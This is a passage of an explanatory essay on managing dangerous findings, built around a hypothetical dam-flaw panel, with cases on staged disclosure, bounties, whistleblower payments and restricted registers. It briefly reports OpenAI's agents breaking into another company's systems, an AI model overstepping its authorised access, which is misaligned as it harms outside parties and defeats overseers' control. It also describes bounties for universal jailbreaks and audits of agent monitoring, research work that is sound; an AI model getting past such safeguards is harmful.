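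Lewis and colleagues think the case for disclosure had to be stronger than usual, because the worst outcome would threaten civilisation and the paper supplied a large part of the information needed to cause it. They do not say that the team was wrong to publish. The team could have told smallpox drug developers privately, which might have achieved much of the benefit. Preventing accidents was harder to do in private, because it meant warning every laboratory that might alter a similar virus, and a warning sent that widely would not have stayed secret.

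### Botulinum "type H": withholding the details

A team led by Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health was more cautious when it announced a supposed new botulinum toxin, "type H", in October 2013, and withheld the genetic sequence. An editor of the journal said that the data "wouldn't be withheld forever", according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

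The department told reporters that federal agencies had wanted the sequence kept secret. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) found that the agencies had made no such recommendation, and the department apologised for the error. At a meeting in May 2012, federal officials had instead asked for a live sample of the bacterium so that they could test the government's stockpiled antitoxins against it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had first requested a sample in 2011, and it arrived in January 2014.

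By December 2014 the CDC had preliminary evidence that an existing antitoxin worked, and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew this, published the sequence. The full results, released in June 2015, showed that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that a licensed antitoxin blocked it completely, CIDRAP reported. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the California researchers had used an older, weaker antitoxin.

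The journal agreed to withhold the sequence in the belief that no antitoxin worked. This was a mistake, and secrecy delayed its correction because the laboratories best placed to show that an antitoxin did work could not get the bacterium or the sequence. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, complained that nobody could critically evaluate the claim. Andreas Rummel, a German researcher, told NPR that even part of the sequence would have helped hospitals identify patients poisoned by the toxin. When Rummel asked for the sequence, Arnon suggested searching Google for Iran and botulinum. If the CDC had received its sample in 2011 and worked at the same pace, it would probably have found that an antitoxin worked before the first papers appeared.

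The alarm over type H was false, but that doesn't show that most such alarms are. The delay in sharing the sample would have been a mistake even if type H had been as dangerous as it seemed, because the government would then have needed the sample more urgently. The team treated strangers, rival scientists and federal laboratories in much the same way, although the case for secrecy applied mainly to strangers.

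A reviewer for the journal agreed that immediate release was too risky and suggested holding back the whole paper for a year or two, until defences were ready. The geneticist Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, praised the team for acting responsibly but thought it should have shared the sequence confidentially under legal agreements. He also wanted safeguards against scientists using secrecy to hinder competitors. A neutral third party could keep the data, or the restriction could expire on a set date.

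The dam panel can avoid this trap by asking a second engineer to repeat the calculation before it decides anything else. It should also avoid conditions for release that secrecy prevents anyone from meeting, such as promising to publish when the repairs are finished if nobody has told the owners that repairs are needed.

### A ladder of four levels

A panel needs some standard options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Navaie describes four for AI safety research. The last column of this table adapts them to the dams.

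| Level | What AI researchers release | What the panel might release |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, data, test methods and overall results | The full calculation |
| Public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, model weights or details of attacks | An account of the weakness without the figures |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who accept conditions | The full calculation, to the owners' engineers |
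| Delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for withholding it now, the rest later | A notice that something is being withheld, then the calculation after the last repair |

Navaie wants to let others check a safety claim without giving them the dangerous capability. Drug companies do something similar when they publish trial plans and side effects but not how to make the drug. This works when the evidence and the dangerous details are in separate documents, but for the dams they are largely in the same one, because the calculation that proves the flaw also shows how to exploit it.

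Redaction can leave the idea hazard in place. A panel that wants to redact should first ask what a competent stranger could work out from the redacted version, and preferably have someone who hasn't seen the original try to do so.

Redaction and controlled access determine who sees what, while delay determines when, so a panel can combine them. For example, it could give the calculation to the owners now, give dam inspectors a redacted account in five years and publish the rest after the last repair.

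At every level of Navaie's ladder, the public learns that the information exists. That makes sense for a laboratory that wants people to trust its safety claims, because outsiders need to know when it has withheld something. A hazard panel needs a further level at which it announces nothing, because even a vague notice about some findings could prompt people to search for them.

### The Paraphrase Project

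The fullest recent example of staged release concerns companies that make DNA to order, which screen orders to avoid making the genes for dangerous proteins. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Microsoft's Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of known toxins that the screening software often missed. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

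Horvitz brought a paper on the finding to the workshop that October. Greg McKelvey, then a biosecurity official at the US National Security Council, advised against distributing it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*. The researchers took the advice and, following a procedure borrowed from computer security, spent ten months working confidentially with screening companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. The Microsoft researchers played the attacker and sent the companies test sequences, and the companies improved their software until it caught almost all of the sequences that seemed most likely to work. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the team delayed public disclosure until companies had widely adopted the patches.

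The team then had to decide how much to publish. It spent several weeks consulting government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, and some urged restraint. The team first sent *Science* a cautious version, which the journal rejected because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz told The Tech that he wasn't surprised, because the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it.

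Redaction alone had failed because a version safe enough for everyone to read was not informative enough for scientists, so the team needed to give different readers different versions. *Science* agreed to this and published the paper in October 2025. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the restricted material.

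1. The team sorted its data and code into tiers by how dangerous they are, from low-risk summaries up to working software.
2. A researcher who wants access gives IBBIS their name, employer and intended use.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the person is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
4. Successful applicants sign an agreement, which includes a promise of confidentiality, before they receive anything.
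5. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk has fallen.
6. If IBBIS can't continue, another trusted organisation takes over.

Microsoft, which wanted the restriction in the Paraphrase Project, also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme indefinitely. The endowment pays for answering requests years later, when the original researchers have moved on and nobody would otherwise have a budget for it. The NSABB had wanted a way to send the withheld flu details to people who needed them, but no agency would take on the job.

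The committee can check that an applicant is a real scientist, but it cannot predict what they will want in ten years. A confidentiality agreement lets IBBIS sue after a leak but cannot get the material back. If IBBIS approved 50 people and each had a 0.2% chance per year of leaking the material, the figure used earlier for very careful panel members, the chance of a leak within ten years would be 63%. Tiers help limit this risk because most applicants may need only the safer tiers. A panel could also let researchers run approved tests on its own computers, so that it never has to hand over the most dangerous files.

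The conditions were also unusually favourable, because a small number of companies could fix the problem with software and the team could test whether the fix worked. By the time the idea became public, it was much less useful to an attacker, at least one who had to order from a company with the new software. The dam engineer may have only a few owners to contact, but has none of the other advantages. The engineer can still follow the same order as the researchers, who told the people who could repair the weakness, waited until most of them had, and then decided what to make public.

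### Graded disclosure for AI risks

AI researchers have proposed similar tiers for risk models, which set out the steps from a hazard to a disaster and estimate the probability of each. A detailed model of how criminals might use AI in a cyberattack helps a government decide where to intervene, but an attacker can also use it to find the route most likely to succeed.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Participants favoured sharing general insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios and figures for trusted technical bodies. Some suggested that a model's structure, meaning which steps depend on which, is often more useful to others than its numbers, which are more sensitive and don't transfer well to new settings. How much detail readers receive could depend on their security clearance or legal duties.

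Workshop participants also asked why anyone would disclose at all, a question that Lewis and colleagues' rule leaves out. A company that describes a danger before it has a fix may face lawsuits and bad publicity, so it has a reason to say nothing even to a trusted body. Participants suggested safe-harbour rules to protect people who report in good faith. They also pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for an industry that was reluctant to give its data directly to regulators.

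*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) covers a case where the secrets belong to the organisation under review. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside an AI company with access much like an employee's. The first, in March 2026, examined how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The public could receive nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary report, or a detailed report with the evidence.

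The least informative levels of disclosure are the safest for the company, but a bare statement that evaluators visited could reassure people who have no idea what the evaluators found. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions.

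Practice has fallen short of this. Outside evaluators investigated OpenAI's agents after the agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, although the evaluators' report did explain how significant the redactions were. A separate report on risks at several AI companies left out some context without marking each omission, so readers could not always tell where something was missing.

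A hazard panel could also usefully state whether redactions affect a report's conclusions. If the panel gives the dam owners a shortened version of the engineer's report, an owner who suspects that the missing pages contain doubts may refuse to spend money. The owner has more reason to act, even without the missing pages, if a named outside expert reads both versions and confirms that the full one supports the same conclusion.

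### When no release would help

For some findings, even the most limited release is too dangerous or would achieve nothing. The panel can then keep quiet, pay for defences that don't reveal why they are needed, or approach a government.

A great advantage of keeping quiet is that the panel can still decide to disclose later. In the meantime, people can watch for signs that others are close to the same discovery and avoid steering anyone towards it, according to a digest of writing on information hazards compiled by Nonlinear, an organisation that starts charitable projects. For the dams, somebody might read new papers on the design and note who requests the old drawings.

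The digest quotes an argument that delay is usually worth more than publishing first, even if somebody else will soon publish less carefully, unless that other disclosure is known to be imminent. A panel can prepare for that case by writing its own warning in advance and keeping it sealed.

Keeping the flaw secret leaves the dams weak, so the panel would also want to fund defences. General defences reveal the least. Better sirens, evacuation plans and lower water levels would save lives after an earthquake as well as an attack, so a government can justify them without mentioning the flaw. It could also offer grants to strengthen dams of twenty old designs, including the one in danger. This would hide the reason for the grants, though nineteen-twentieths of the work might not be needed to fix the flaw.

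Software can sometimes hide the reason more easily. Nonlinear describes a proposal by SecureDNA, a DNA screening project, to block orders for dangerous sequences without revealing which sequences its experts consider dangerous. Only the discoverer and perhaps a couple of other experts would know that a particular sequence was on the list, but everyone would be protected from it. This requires a point that every attacker has to pass through, such as a company that makes DNA, and the dams have no such point.

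Unlike a private panel, governments can order repairs, pay for them and keep classified files. But telling a government means telling an unknown number of officials, and some governments might be interested in the weapon. Public bodies may also have to hand over documents on request. Arnon, a state employee, worried that anyone could ask for the toxin's sequence under California's Public Records Act. NPR later used the same law to obtain internal emails about the case.

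The panel should therefore settle how it will share findings before it has any to send. It could ask a ministry, in general terms, which office would receive a dangerous finding, how many people would read it and which law would protect it. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar agreement for AI assessments, covering how serious a concern must be, which government body would hear of it and what would stay redacted. The evaluators would normally go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the company's board or a similar body, and to the government only if those steps failed or the threat was very serious. That order suits a company that can fix its own systems. With the dams, the panel might go to a government early, because no single owner can make the others act.

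### Mirror life: choosing publicity

In December 2024, a group of scientists made public a potentially catastrophic danger that they had discussed in private. Writing in *Science*, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things consistently use one form of each. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody can make them yet, and the group thought that doing so was probably at least a decade away.

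The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells themselves, published a long technical report alongside their warning. They recommended that nobody try to make mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed that it was safe, and asked funders not to support work with that goal.

Lewis and colleagues' tests help explain why publicity was reasonable here. The idea of mirror organisms was already old, so the warning revealed less than a new discovery would have. Making one would take skilled, well-funded laboratories years of work, which put it out of reach of most people who might want to misuse it. Those most likely to create the danger were well-meaning researchers moving towards it step by step, in many countries and several fields. A private list could not have reached them all, and the most effective defence was for them to stop.

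The warning still carried a risk, because any state looking for a terrible weapon could learn from it that respected biologists considered this one plausible, and could also use the decade's notice. The group was betting that the research community would change course faster than an attacker could build a programme.

There are some signs that it did. Scientists, funders and policy experts met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research should stop and how to enforce a limit. Setting that limit proved difficult. The group had wanted to leave room for work on individual mirror-image molecules, some of which could make long-lasting drugs, and researchers in that field worried that restrictions would spread to them. They could at least argue about this openly, because nobody would be able to build the organism for years, whereas anyone who learned of the flaw in the dams could use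 it at once.

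## How to pay for dangerous findings and what to publish about the payment

The engineer has spent months on her report, and may have paid a lawyer and risked her job to send it. The panel has good reason to pay her, and the promise of money might persuade others to report dangers they would otherwise keep to themselves. But the panel can't tell what a finding is worth until it has read it, and by then it no longer needs to pay.

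Kenneth Arrow described this paradox for information in general in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Inventors can partly avoid it with a patent, which lets them show people an invention and still control its use. A patent wouldn't help the engineer, because patents are public documents.

If the panel paid the average value of past reports for each new one without reading it, it would attract more worthless reports and underpay for genuine ones. Arrow suggested that a buyer who can't inspect information might set its price this way. If a genuine report is worth $1 million to the panel and one report in 500 is genuine, everyone would get $2,000, including the engineer.

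The engineer could instead trust the panel to pay after reading her report, but it might then refuse. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who worked out how to find longitude at sea. He waited forty years for his reward because officials kept changing the conditions after they had seen his clock. A software company that cheats a bug hunter risks losing other bug hunters, because the one it cheated can complain in public. But the engineer couldn't explain what the panel had refused to pay for without revealing the flaw.

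### Letting AI agents read the secret

Stephenson and colleagues propose using an AI agent as the buyer because, unlike a person, it can be made to forget a secret after reading it. The agent would run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter.

Suppose an invention is worth $100,000 if an investor backs it, and the inventor could earn $40,000 from it on her own. If she explains it before they agree on a deal, the investor can use it without paying her. She therefore keeps it secret and earns $40,000, and the other $60,000 is lost. With the sealed hardware, the sale goes as follows.

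1. The inventor and the investor each load an AI agent into the hardware, and the investor sets the most that their agent may spend.
2. The inventor's agent reveals the whole invention to the investor's agent.
3. The investor's agent examines it, and either offers a price or withdraws.
4. If the inventor's agent accepts, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor.
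5. If either agent withdraws, the hardware deletes everything.

The agents split the $60,000 gain equally, so the price is $70,000 and the investor keeps $30,000. In general, if the inventor could earn a fraction *a* of the value on their own, the price is (1 + *a*)/2 of the value. Stephenson and colleagues prove that, with perfect agents and secure enough hardware, the inventor always reveals everything and both sides do better than they would without the hardware.

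Real agents make mistakes, but the spending limit reduces the resulting losses. In one of the paper's examples, the best possible invention is worth 1 and the inventor's share is 60%. Without a limit, the investor loses money on average once the agent's pricing errors can exceed 0.4 in either direction. A limit raises that threshold to 0.6.

The hardware can also fail, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among five companies' machines so that any three can reconstruct it. They estimate that three companies conspiring to steal it would have a 4.4% chance of being caught, and that each would then lose about $7.5 billion in business. The expected loss is roughly $330 million each, or about $1 billion for the three together, so stealing a secret pays only if it is worth more than that. They admit these assumptions are rough.

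An agent could judge more kinds of claims than a zero-knowledge proof can cover. It could read the engineer's calculation, question her agent about it and look for errors, but it couldn't inspect a real dam. Stephenson and colleagues point out that a buyer who sees only proofs may ask the wrong questions. For example, someone who wants a forklift might buy an elephant after seeing only a proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds.

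### Why forgetting matters more for a hazard

People who reject a hazard report but remember it can endanger everyone downstream, whereas an investor who remembers a rejected invention can cheat only its inventor. If two panels turn the engineer down before a third one pays, and each has five members, fifteen people know about the flaw instead of five. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking it each year, as assumed earlier, the chance of a leak within ten years rises from 64% to 95%. It would have stayed at 64% if the first two panels had used agents that forgot the report.

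Deleting a rejected report can also do harm. If a panel rejects a report over its price, the dams stay weak and the panel no longer knows about the weakness, whereas an investor who walks away only loses a bargain. A panel should therefore not haggle. It could fix the price in advance and tell its agent to accept every report that passes a published test, so that the hardware deletes only reports that fail. Even then, nobody could review a mistaken rejection unless the reporter tried again.

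The $1 billion estimate is also less reassuring for a hazard, because it assumes that thieves want money and fear losing customers. A government looking for a weapon might care about neither, and most of the damage would fall on people who had no part in the sale. The hardware also controls only the buyer's copy, so the engineer, who still remembers the flaw, can reveal or sell it to someone else.

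### Do the agents know when they are safe?

An AI agent can learn what kind of machine it is running on only from its prompt, which may include an attestation, a certificate from the hardware showing that the right program is running. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether such evidence changes how much an agent reveals. They gave ten language models ten inventions to sell, in four situations, and ran each combination five times, for 2,000 runs. Another model scored each answer from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything).

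| What the selling agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The hardware is not secure | 0.30 |
| The hardware is secure, with no certificate | 0.45 |
| The hardware is secure, and the certificate is valid | 0.47 |
| The hardware is secure, but the certificate failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the certificate failed. With a valid certificate, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, but three models revealed less than they had with no certificate, and GPT-4o's score fell by 0.53. An earlier experiment with the board game Diplomacy had also disappointed Bottazzi and Park, because models that could negotiate under these protections formed fewer and weaker alliances.

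A panel would welcome the agent's caution after a failed certificate. The rise from 0.30 to 0.45 is more worrying, because a thief can also write "this hardware is secure" in a prompt. The engineer's own software should check the certificate before it sends anything, so that her agent never has to judge whether the hardware is secure. Her agent might still hold back part of her calculation, and the panel's agent might then reject a sound report as incomplete.

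Bottazzi and Park did not use real sealed hardware or real certificates. Testing with them would be difficult because nobody outside the hardware can see how much an agent reveals. Newer models may also behave differently. For now, a panel would be unwise to rely on such agents for its most dangerous reports.

### A prize for dangerous ideas

Even if a panel could buy dangerous findings safely, paying for them might lead people to produce more of them. One critic of the proposed bounty called it "a prize for people to come up with new dangerous ideas", and another added that people might later publish those ideas elsewhere. The proposal described publicity as an advantage, because a large bounty would make headlines and get more people thinking about such risks.

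Suppose ten people a year each come across a serious hazard during other work, and six report it. With a bounty, nine of the ten report. But the bounty also prompts other people to search, and they find twenty more hazards and report eighteen. Unreported hazards fall from four to three, but people now know of thirty hazards instead of ten, and any of them could leak from a finder or from the panel. The bounty is worthwhile only if the panel can do something about most of the extra twenty, or if someone malicious would soon have found them anyway.

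Bounties attract searchers. In a 2023 report on bounties for AI safety, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that software bug bounties draw about one participant per $50 of prize money. At that rate, a $1 million bounty would draw 20,000 people, though the pattern may not hold for such a large sum or a different kind of task. In 2022, OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on ChatGPT's problems, which offered 20 prizes of $500 in credits and received 1,500 entries. One researcher thought that none of the entries had taught the company anything valuable.

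A bounty that grows with a risk's likelihood gives a dishonest reporter a reason to make the risk more likely, for example by building a working version of a weapon that had existed only as a design. Arrow described a similar problem with insurance. Insurers won't cover a building for more than it is worth, because the owner would then have a reason to burn it down.

Someone who sells a finding still has it, so a dishonest reporter could take the panel's money and then sell the finding to a criminal. The reporter could also demand more money for staying silent. The engineer couldn't make that threat credibly, but an extortionist who doesn't care about the towns could. If the panel pays such a demand even once, it shows everyone else that threats work. The panel should therefore announce in advance that it pays fixed sums for reports and nothing for silence, although that rule would be hard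 to keep if a threat looked real.

### Ways to weaken the incentive

The proposer intended to pay only for broad new categories of risk, which would stop someone from inventing one virus after another and collecting a bounty for each. This rule would also exclude the engineer, because dam collapse is already a known risk. Searching for new categories is also particularly dangerous, because a new category may be an idea hazard.

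A panel could refuse to pay for findings from deliberate searches. The engineer would still qualify, because she found the flaw while checking old drawings. A searcher could falsely claim to have found a flaw during other work, so the panel would need evidence such as dated work records, which would probably reveal the reporter's name and employer. The rule would also exclude some useful searches. When a company can repair its own product and invites people to look for weaknesses, the purpose of the bounty is to encourage deliberate searching. The panel could pay for searches in those cases and refuse to pay for the rest.

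The panel could deal with resale more directly by setting conditions on later publication. It could make the reporter sign a confidentiality agreement, but it can't sue someone whose name it doesn't know. It could pay an anonymous reporter in instalments, say $100,000 a year for ten years instead of $1 million at once, and stop if the finding became public. She would have a reason to keep quiet, but she would lose the remaining instalments if somebody else published the same idea. Instalments also wouldn't stop her from selling the finding to a criminal who offered $2 million. If the dams take ten years to repair, the panel could save the largest instalment for the end, when the secret has lost most of its value to an attacker.

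If a hotline pays nothing, people have no financial reason to invent hazards. The proposer agreed that an unpaid hotline would select for people who want to help, though fun or fame might still motivate some people to search for hazards. But honest reporters may not be able to afford to come forward. Whistleblower Network News quotes a passage in which the US Senate committee that worked on financial whistleblower rewards recognised that people who tell the truth may risk "career suicide".

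As a compromise, the panel could cover only the reporter's losses. The engineer might claim $20,000 for her lawyer, $25,000 for three months of unpaid work, and a year's salary if her employer dismissed her. This follows the insurers' rule, because few people would spend years looking for hazards if they could only recover their expenses. A criminal could offer more, but people who would sell to criminals are poor candidates for a reward anyway. The dam panel could start with this arrangement and offer prizes only for flaws that somebody can fix quickly.

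### What the winner's profession reveals

Suppose the panel announces that it has paid for a dangerous finding, and an observer thinks the finding is equally likely to concern dams, viruses, power grids or AI. The observer then learns that the money went to a dam engineer.

Suppose 85% of reporters report dangers in their own field, and the rest are spread evenly over the other three. Learning the winner's profession then raises the probability that the finding concerns dams from 25% to 85%, and lowers the probability of each other field to 5%. Four equally likely fields represent 2 bits of uncertainty, and the new probabilities leave about 0.85 bits, so the observer has learned about 1.15 bits. The observer can also look up which dams the winner has worked on.

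If the payment depends on how serious the finding is, publishing the amount can reveal as much as publishing the name. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has this problem because it pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects from offenders. Its record award of $279 million must have come from penalties between $930 million and $2.79 billion, and few cases are that large. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the award went to a whistleblower in the case of the telecoms company Ericsson, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Alexander Platt on the Whistleblower Industrial Complex*. The newspaper may have had other sources, but anyone could have used the size of the award to narrow down the possible cases.

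A panel can hide these clues in several ways.

| What the panel does | What it hides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the name | The reporter's profession | Outsiders can't tell whether a panel member's friend got the money |
| Pays everyone the same amount | How serious the finding is | Someone who reports a catastrophic danger earns no more than someone who reports a moderate one |
| Announces several payments together | When each payment happened | The panel may wait years for enough payments |
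| Delays the announcement | Links to other events, such as the engineer leaving her job | Future reporters have no evidence yet that the panel pays |
| Publishes only yearly totals | The size of each payment | One large payment to a favourite looks the same as several fair ones |

Some of these measures interfere with each other. If every payment is $50,000 and the panel publishes a yearly total of $150,000, readers can work out that it paid three times. Varying the amounts would hide the number of payments, but then anyone who learned the size of a payment could guess how serious the finding was.

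Publishing only the combined total of several payments hides individual amounts best when there are many payments. Fuson (2026), in *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*, reported awards by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets. Readers can work out from the total that the average award was about $10.5 million, but not what any one person received. A hazard panel that pays once every two years would need a decade to have five payments to combine.

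If a panel keeps its payments completely secret, people who might report a hazard have no proof that it pays at all. The SEC denied every award in the first quarter of its 2026 financial year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, and advocates warned that people might stop sending tips. Those people could at least see the SEC's denials, which a completely secret panel would hide. Instead of keeping everything secret, a hazard panel could publish its payment rules and show that it holds enough money, and an outside auditor could confirm that it had followed the rules.

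### How the SEC pays anonymous whistleblowers

The SEC avoids Arrow's paradox because Congress requires it to pay anyone who voluntarily provides original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The whistleblower has to reveal everything first, but the SEC can't then decide that the information was worthless, because the penalty determines its value. A hazard panel has no such measure, because the harm it prevents never occurs.

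The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how the SEC sets the percentage it pays a whistleblower. The SEC raises the award for important information and help with the investigation. It lowers the award for taking part in the offence or waiting unreasonably long to report it, and in 2025 it cut four awards for participation and eight for delay. If the largest possible award is $5 million or less and the whistleblower did nothing wrong, the SEC normally pays the full 30%. A hazard panel could adopt the same reductions and refuse to pay anyone who had made a danger worse.

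The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year and paid $60 million to 48 people. That is roughly one award for every 560 tips, although many awards relate to tips from earlier years. Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in 2025. A panel that accepts anonymous reports couldn't enforce such a ban, because a banned person could return under another codename.

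*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in total in the financial year ending in September 2026. A few awards usually make up most of the money. In August, when the total was $88 million, three people had received nearly 90% of it, according to Whistleblower Network News. Two other orders did not state the amount.

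Whistleblowers can file anonymously through a lawyer, but they must tell the SEC who they are before it pays them. The SEC removes identifying details from the award orders it publishes, but other people may be able to work out some of them. WFTV's *Whistleblower's tip leads to $20M SEC award in Florida case* (2026), a local television station's report, connected one award with Florida lawyers and an alleged scheme to manipulate securities. The SEC also posts a notice of every case large enough to qualify for an award, so observers have a list of cases that an award might relate to.

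The engineer could use a lawyer in the same way. The lawyer would check her expenses and pass on the money without reading her report, and the panel would read the report without learning her name. The lawyer can still guess what she found from knowing that a hazard panel paid a dam engineer, so the panel should count the lawyer as someone who could leak the idea.

### Secrecy and favouritism

Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, used freedom of information requests to study who benefits from these programmes. About a quarter of the SEC's awards went to clients of lawyers who used to work there, and one law firm's clients received a fifth of the money, according to News From The States' *Kansas professor urges greater federal transparency, oversight of corporate whistleblower programs*. At the CFTC, a single firm's clients received nearly two-thirds. Platt accepted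 that the agencies must protect whistleblowers, but accused them of using anonymity "as an excuse to also hide embarrassing or controversial information", as quoted in KU Law's *Study shows whistleblower programs marred by cronyism, mismanagement, secrecy* (2022).

Whistleblower Network News, which supports whistleblower rewards, disputed this in *FOIA Documents Discredit Articles Attacking SEC Whistleblower Program*. It said the records identified the lawyers in all but three cases, along with the amounts or percentages and the decisions. Platt's figures also don't prove favouritism, because former SEC lawyers may know what makes a strong case and turn away weak ones. Distinguishing skill from favouritism would require comparing the tips themselves, including the unsuccessful ones, and outsiders can't see most of those.

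A private panel may have no legal duty to release records, so it needs another way to show that it isn't paying its friends. An auditor could compare the recipients' names with those of the panel members' relatives, colleagues and business partners without reading any findings. If the panel pays through lawyers, they could give the names directly to the auditor, so that the panel never learns them. The auditor would still see the recipients' professions, which carried more than half of the information in the four-field example. Even so, having one auditor sign a short public statement every year is much safer than publishing a list of recipients.

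### OpenAI's private biology bounties

OpenAI's bounties are closer to a hazard panel's work, because they concern information that could help someone make a biological weapon. The company pays for "universal jailbreaks", single prompts that get a model past its safeguards on a set of dangerous questions. Its *Bio Bug Bounty* (July 2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten test questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (April 2026) kept the top prize at $25,000 for a test with five questions.

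In July 2026 OpenAI turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). From July 28, the programme covered only GPT-5.6, and OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes. Applicants give their name, employer and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the April terms, the agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

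This design avoids several of the problems with a general bounty. OpenAI chooses the questions, so participants earn nothing for thinking of a new biological danger. The company can test a prompt in minutes and then try to block it. Because it has published the reward and the test in advance, it can't easily claim that a successful prompt is worthless. The reward for full success is fixed, so its size doesn't show how harmful the answers were.

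The engineer couldn't use such a scheme without giving up her anonymity, and nobody could write the test for her flaw before she found it. The agreements protect the public from dangerous prompts, but they also protect OpenAI from embarrassment. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that private bounties can lead people to keep quiet about AI failures they would otherwise have published. It recommended that public bounties release every submission that is safe to release, and that organisers check each year whether advances in AI have made the bounties too dangerous to continue.

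A hazard panel that uses confidentiality agreements could limit this problem by letting reporters discuss how the panel treated them, as long as they don't reveal the finding or its field. If a panel broke its promise to pay the engineer, she could then say so publicly, but only anonymously through her lawyer, because her name would suggest that the finding was about the dams.

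## How to keep a restricted list of dangerous risks

After the panel has paid the engineer, it has to keep her report for the decade or more that repairs may take. Under the bounty proposal, the report would have gone on a private list of risks too dangerous to mention in public. A list whose entries are known only to authorised people is a restricted register.

### What a register is for

Suppose another engineer reports the same flaw four years later. A register helps the panel recognise the repeat, so that it doesn't pay twice or brief a second group of specialists, any of whom could leak the flaw. The repeat also shows that two people have found the flaw independently. Someone malicious may soon find it too, so the panel should push for faster repairs. Repeats do happen in software, and the confirmed findings on Anthropic's vulnerability dashboard (2026) include some real bugs that turned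 out to be known already.

A register can also show what different dangers have in common. If six entries could each end with a flooded town, the general defences discussed earlier, such as sirens, would help against all of them. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a similar approach to national emergencies, in which the country prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services.

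The list's third use is to keep a record for future panel members. If members serve for five years, everyone who decided the engineer's case will have left the panel by the time the last dam is repaired. Their successors need to know which event should prompt publication, who has read the calculation and whether the panel still owes the engineer money.

An entry that serves only as a reminder needs just a case number, the location of the full report, a list of readers and the event that reopens the case. The panel can store the calculation elsewhere. But the panel also needs some description of the danger to recognise a duplicate or plan a defence, and a thief would want that description most.

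### One place to steal from

Suppose a panel keeps each of its 20 findings in a separate safe, and each safe has a 1% chance per year of being robbed. On average, the panel loses one finding every five years. If it moves all 20 into one safe with the same 1% chance, the average loss doesn't change, but each year there is now a 1% chance of losing all 20 at once.

The yearly chance of theft probably won't stay at 1%, though. A safe with 20 findings is worth more effort to a thief, and if that raises the chance to 5%, the panel loses an average of one finding a year. But one safe is easier to guard than 20, and if better guarding cuts the chance to 0.2%, the average falls to one finding every 25 years. A register is therefore safer than scattered files only if better guarding outweighs the extra effort from thieves.

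Some findings are also more dangerous together. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that most attacks need several pieces of information, and a register might hold two of them in neighbouring entries. Even the entries' titles would help an attacker, because they show which dangers a group of experts took seriously.

The other main objection is that outsiders can't check what is on the list. Scientists could correct the mistaken alarm over botulinum "type H" because the discovery had been announced, even though the sequence was secret. If the claim had appeared only on a restricted list, the laboratories that disproved it would not have known to test it. A panel could also use the list to hide a report that embarrassed a friend or a donor.

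### Do collectors attract hazards?

*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a forum post, makes a more general case against people who collect dangerous secrets. It argues from the saying "two people can keep a secret if one of them is dead" that a secret is stable only if nobody, one person or everybody knows it. The post also claims that nothing can be extremely dangerous once everybody knows how it works, so a small group that keeps a secret protects nobody and only gains an advantage over everyone else. It recommends that anyone who shares a dangerous secret with even one other person go through some form of responsible disclosure with their government and then tell the world.

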